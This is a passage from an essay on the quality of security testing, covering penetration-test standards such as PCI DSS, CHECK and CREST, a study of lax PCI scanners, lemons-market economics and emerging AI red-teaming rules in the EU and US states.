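Many penetration testers combine a list with free exploration, as Happe and Cito's interviewees did when testing web applications. The OpenMRS results support combining them. Together the two manual methods found 198 flaws, 161 more than the test cases alone and 13 more than exploration alone. But none of these studies varied how testers divided their time, so they don't show how many hours a firm should reserve for exploration.

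The order may also matter, because people who see a list first may find it hard to think beyond it. Feffer and colleagues' review includes instructions from KAIST, a Korean university, under which testers first think of their own attacks and get a card of suggested strategies only if they are stuck. Anthropic's instructions, also in the review, give sample topics but add "please make up your own!" The review notes that psychologists have found since the 1950s that telling people to be creative can help them produce ideas, though the effect depends on the rest of the instructions. It does not compare KAIST's order with showing the suggestions first.

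Organisers can also recruit testers with different backgrounds. The KAIST exercise on stereotypes of Korea's regional universities used people with experience of them, who might recognise an insult that an outsider would miss. The exercises in the review drew on crowdworkers, members of the public, doctors and security professionals. Mixing backgrounds seems sensible, but neither experiment compared a mixed team with a uniform one. The ten professionals on the university network had similar jobs but found mostly different flaws, so adding more testers of the same kind may help too.

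A written procedure can require testers to spread their effort across many targets. In *The Industrial Age of Hacking*, Nosco, Marrero and colleagues observed that hackers tend to choose one piece of software and study it for a long time before they know whether it has any bugs. They devised a process in which novices prepare many programs for fuzzing, an automated technique that feeds a program unusual inputs until something breaks. A novice who gets stuck writes down what they have learned and moves on, and experts take over only the programs that the novices could not prepare.

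The researchers compared this process with the usual approach, using two teams over two successive weeks, and found that the broad search worked better. Two teams are a small sample. The process also relies on fuzzing, so it might not suit a test of one hospital's records system. Still, the comparison shows that testers can follow a procedure without narrowing their search.

Checklists can also improve if people add what exploratory testers find. Austin recommended extending the certification criteria with "misuse cases", which describe what an attacker would try rather than what the software should do. The next tester would then check for those flaws routinely and could spend the exploration time looking for new ones.

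All of these remedies take time or money that many organisations may not want to spend. Elder (2024), in *Applying Software Security Assessments in Realistic Contexts*, found that using more techniques can improve results, but that practitioners often consider a lower baseline enough.

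## Testing required by law or contract, and the market for cheap tests

Many organisations buy a security test because a rule or a customer requires one. Those that only want to meet the requirement have little reason to pay for more than the minimum. Penetration testers have worked in this kind of market for years, and new laws are starting to create similar demand for AI red-teaming.

### The payment-card standard

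Businesses that take card payments must follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), published by a council that Visa, Mastercard and other card companies formed. The duty comes from contracts rather than law. A shop that cannot show it complies may lose the bank account it uses to receive card payments.

The standard requires an approved company to scan the shop's systems from the internet every three months, and a penetration tester to attack them at least once a year and after any major change. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 SAQ D for Merchants* (2024), the penetration test must cover all the systems around the card data, from inside and outside the network. The shop must then fix the exploitable weaknesses and repeat the test to confirm the repairs.

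The rules are looser about how to test and who may do it. The shop must write down a method that includes "industry-accepted penetration testing approaches", but can choose which ones. The tester must be "qualified" and independent of the people who run the systems, but can be an employee and needs no certificate. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2015) lists several certificates as possible signs of skill, but says the Council does not validate or endorse them.

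The PCI Security Standards Council's *Requirement 11.3 Penetration Testing* (2008) distinguished penetration tests from scans. Seven years later, the Council wrote in its guidance that the difference "still causes confusion within the industry".

### CHECK and CREST

Britain has stricter rules for tests of government systems. Under its CHECK scheme, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) approves companies to test the public sector and critical national infrastructure. The NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) requires the leader of each test to hold a "Principal" title from the UK Cyber Security Council, and the other testers to hold at least a "Practitioner" title. All of them need security clearance.

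CHECK also has its own method. The company and the client agree which threats to consider, and the company must test each threat against every major part of the system. The report must list the systems left out, explain any sampling, and record any restrictions the client imposed. If a client insists on a test the company considers inappropriate, the report must include the company's advice and the client's decision.

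CREST is a non-profit industry body that approves companies and examines individual testers. In 2015, according to Knowles and colleagues, it assessed companies' methods, security practices and staff training, and required a complaints procedure. CREST estimated that testers needed 2,500 hours of experience for its lowest certificate, 6,000 for the next and 10,000 for the one above that. These requirements cover testers' skill and companies' procedures, not the quality of individual tests. CREST did not audit its members' reports, whereas the government reviewed CHECK reports.

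### Six certificates for one flawed shop

Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, measured how well PCI scans enforce the standard. They built an online shop with 35 flaws, 29 of which an external scanner could in principle detect, and asked six scanning services to certify it. After each scan, they fixed only what the service required, until the service issued a certificate.

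| Service | Price | Approved by the Council | Flaws detected, out of 29 | Flaws left when certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,995 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| 2 | $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| 3 | $67 a month | No | 7 | 25 |
| 4 | $495 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| 5 | $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| 6 | $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 20 |

All six services certified the shop while it still accepted customers' login details over an unencrypted connection. None detected either of two SQL injection flaws. All six noticed that anyone on the internet could reach the shop's database. The Council's rules make this an automatic failure, but four services did not require a repair.

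Price was a poor guide to quality. Service 4 used Service 1's scanning system and gave the same results for a sixth of the price, and the $250 service left fewer flaws than either. The Council's approval guaranteed little. A service must pass a supervised trial on a test system to be approved, yet three of the four approved services left at least 15 flaws.

The researchers also scanned 1,203 real online shops and found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them. They assumed that most of these shops had passed a PCI scan, but could not confirm it. The study did not cover PCI penetration tests, which ought to find more flaws.

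There is evidence of superficial work in penetration testing too. In Knowles and colleagues' survey for Lancaster University and the British Standards Institution (BSI), sellers complained that competitors were selling vulnerability assessments as penetration tests. One said buyers only wanted "a tick in the box" and resented testers finding problems. Sellers stand to gain from disparaging cheaper rivals, but the client who described reports as Nessus output in PDF format did not.

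### Whether the requirements raised the minimum

A bad test can still be better than none. Even the weakest scanning service made Rahaman and colleagues repair three flaws in their test shop. The requirement may also have had some effect on real shops. All six services had made the researchers stop outsiders from browsing the test shop's folders, and none of the 1,203 real shops they scanned had that flaw. Only one service had objected to a missing safeguard on scripts loaded from other websites, and 63% of the real shops lacked it. However, shops may have avoided the first flaw for other reasons, such as safer default settings.

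The evidence on the British schemes is more favourable, but it consists of opinions. Most of the people Knowles and colleagues interviewed said the schemes had raised testers' skills and made firms more professional. However, 18 of the 32 sellers interviewed worked for CREST members and ten for CHECK companies, so many were praising credentials that they used to win business.

The same survey found that some public bodies kept systems out of their CHECK tests to avoid bad results. One client said that root-cause analysis "rarely happens" in CHECK reports. The schemes seem to have been better at setting minimum standards for testers than for what the tests cover.

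### Why buyers choose the cheapest report

In 1970, the economist George Akerlof explained how bad products can drive out good ones. TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007) quotes a simple version of his argument. A town has 100 used cars for sale, 50 worth $2,000 each and 50 worth $1,000 each. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they might offer the average, $1,500. The owners of the good cars won't sell at that price, so only the bad cars remain and the price falls to about $1,000.

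*A Security Market for Lemons* (Schneier, 2007) applied this argument to security products, and it also fits security tests. Suppose a thorough test is worth $20,000 to a client and a quick scan is worth $2,000. A client who thinks half the firms offer each, but can't tell which firms are which, will pay at most $11,000. If a thorough test costs $15,000 to carry out, careful firms would lose money selling one to that client.

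A reader of Schneier's essay objected that software companies want repeat business and so have a reputation to protect. This is a good objection if customers eventually discover what they bought, but a client whose tester missed a flaw may not find out for years, if ever. One client told Knowles and colleagues that "it almost feels like you need to be an expert yourself" to hire a tester.

Testing requirements bring in buyers who may not care about quality. If a $1,000 report and a $15,000 report both satisfy the bank, a client who wants nothing more will buy the cheaper one, even if the difference in quality is obvious. A client who faces penalties for whatever the tester finds may prefer the worse test.

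Accreditation helps a client who wants a good test to find skilled testers, but an indifferent client can hire the same testers and give them too little to examine. Rules about report contents make such shortcuts visible, but they only help if someone reads the report and objects. CHECK, for example, requires the report to record the client's restrictions.

According to the NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide* (2024), CHECK companies must send the NCSC their reports on all but the most secret systems, and the NCSC examines a random sample. It can use the results to press a weak company to improve, but it shares them only with that company, so buyers cannot use them to choose a better one. The NCSC also warns in the guide that it has not assessed whether any company can analyse specialist technology, such as industrial equipment.

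Private customers usually have less information to judge by. *No Silver Bullet* (2025), a study of Danish software suppliers, found that clients often accepted an audit report from an established firm without further checks. Suppliers also showed clients their penetration test reports, but one participant pointed out that a new vulnerability could make a test obsolete within an hour.

### Who must test AI systems

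The EU AI Act's *Article 55* has applied since August 2025 to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most powerful ones. They must evaluate these models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and conduct and document adversarial testing. The article does not name any protocol or tool. The Act's *Recital 114* says the testing may be internal or external, so developers do not have to hire outsiders.

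The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is more demanding, but signing it is voluntary. Developers that sign must test their own models and also have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate them. They are exempt from the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already gone through the process, or if they looked for qualified evaluators early enough and could not find any.

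If the EU set a high bar for evaluators while few people could meet it, more developers could use the second exemption by claiming that nobody suitable was available. The Code gives examples of suitable backgrounds, such as a relevant PhD or three years of relevant work, but does not require a certificate. The table compares the EU rules with the two older schemes.

| Rule | Method | Tester's qualification | How much testing is enough |
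|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS | Any "industry-accepted" approach | "Qualified", but no certificate needed | A yearly test of all systems around the card data |
| CHECK | The NCSC's own | Professional title and security clearance | Each agreed threat against each major component |
| Article 55 | Unnamed "standardised protocols" | None | The "state of the art" |
| Code of Practice | Mostly the developer's choice | Examples, but no certificate needed | The developer's own risk limits, with reasons |

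CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regards the Code's safety chapter as a minimum standard that may influence what other countries expect. As a red-teaming standard, the chapter is closer to PCI DSS than to CHECK.

American state laws have so far mainly required disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, their use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks. It does not specify how to attack a model, what qualifications evaluators need or how much testing to do. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Those duties also let the developer choose the method, the tester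 and the amount of testing.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An annual audit does not have to involve red-teaming. An auditor could check a company's records and confirm that it followed its published framework, even a weak one, without attacking a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends making adversarial testing a core part of audits for security and misuse, instead of relying on checklists.

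Some federal proposals would require outside testing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), along with evaluators based inside the labs. Anthropic had earlier circulated a draft bill in Congress that would not require evaluators to have a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It is reasonable to oppose licences while nobody knows which skills an exam should measure. But unless a regulator judges the evaluators' work, developers could hire whichever evaluator is cheapest or least likely to cause trouble.

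### What the market sells

Automated AI tests can be very cheap. The garak scan in *When Scanners Lie* cost just under $15, and the software was free. By comparison, *VulnBot* (2025) gives typical prices of $349 to $1,499 for a basic scan of an ordinary website and $700 to $5,999 for scans of web applications. The $15 does not cover the time a person spends choosing the settings, checking the judge and reading the answers, which is what a client most needs to pay for. A firm could skip that work, put the scan in a well-designed report and sell it as "AI red-teaming", much as others sold scans as penetration tests.

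Some tools generate tests from the buyer's own rules. Red Hat promotes asago, an open-source framework that it says turns governance policies into red-teaming tests and speeds up compliance. For example, if a policy forbids an agent to reveal customers' addresses, software could generate many prompts that ask for them. This could save a lot of work, but the claim of faster compliance is the vendor's, and such tests will tend to miss risks that the policy omits. If the policy mentions only addresses, an agent could pass every test and still reveal customers' medical records.

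Sellers also try to influence the rules. Booth and Woolslayer, in *The EU’s GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI*, write that their employer, HackerOne, commented on drafts of the Code and stressed practices such as red-teaming. Its advice may be sound, but HackerOne sells red-teaming and stands to gain if more companies have to buy tests.

Certificates for AI red-teamers have also started to appear. Neither Article 55 nor the Code requires one, so a certificate's usefulness depends on the quality of its exam. CREST's estimates of experience would be hard to copy, because 10,000 hours takes nearly six years at about 1,700 working hours a year, and ChatGPT is only four years old. A practical exam on systems with planted weaknesses would show more about a candidate's skill than a count of hours, if the examiners kept changing the systems.

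### When cheap tests are a good sign

A service becomes a commodity when buyers treat every seller's version as interchangeable and choose by price. Knowles and colleagues recommended standard names for different levels of testing, partly to counter commoditisation. Yet in Lancaster University's press release for the same survey, Knowles said that standard names would "aid the commoditisation of penetration testing". Both can be true, because if "vulnerability assessment" had a fixed meaning, buyers could safely choose one by price, and firms that did more could explain what the extra money bought.

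In *Apples, Pears, and Oranges*, Bos (2025) argues that penetration testing "is not a commodity service". Bos, who works for the testing firm TrustedSec, complains about rivals that run a few scans and send the client a templated report. Bos advises buyers to ask whether a firm follows PTES, but that question alone won't expose a superficial test, because PTES's lowest level of intelligence gathering consists mainly of running automated tools. Bos's other questions are more useful, such as whether the firm exploits the weaknesses it finds and what it does after breaking in.

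For routine checks, low prices and interchangeable products are a sign of maturity. Happe and Cito's interviewees used automated baseline scans to guarantee a minimum of quality. These scans also save the attention of testers, one of whom lost motivation after three or four days on a monotonous web test. But sellers can compete on price before their products are interchangeable. The PCI services all sold the same certificate, although they detected from 7 to 21 of the 29 flaws. AI scanning has the same problem. In 2024, garak and PyRIT reported jailbreak success rates of 55% and 9% for the same model.

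Treating exploratory testing as a commodity threatens its quality. The two professionals with the most findings on the university network seem to have had none in common, so a client would have been wrong to treat them as interchangeable. Competition on price also encourages firms to cut the hours that testers spend looking beyond the checklist, and the client can't easily tell what the testers would have found in that time.

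Regulators could counter this by testing the firms themselves. Rahaman and colleagues spent only $1,198 on scans, helped by two free trials. An AI regulator could similarly build a chatbot with planted weaknesses, hire firms to test it without revealing that it was the client, and publish what each firm found. It would need the legal power to publish, because some PCI scanning companies forbid customers to release such results, and Rahaman and colleagues had to leave out the companies' names. If any client might be the regulator, firms would have a reason to do careful work even for clients who only wanted a certificate.
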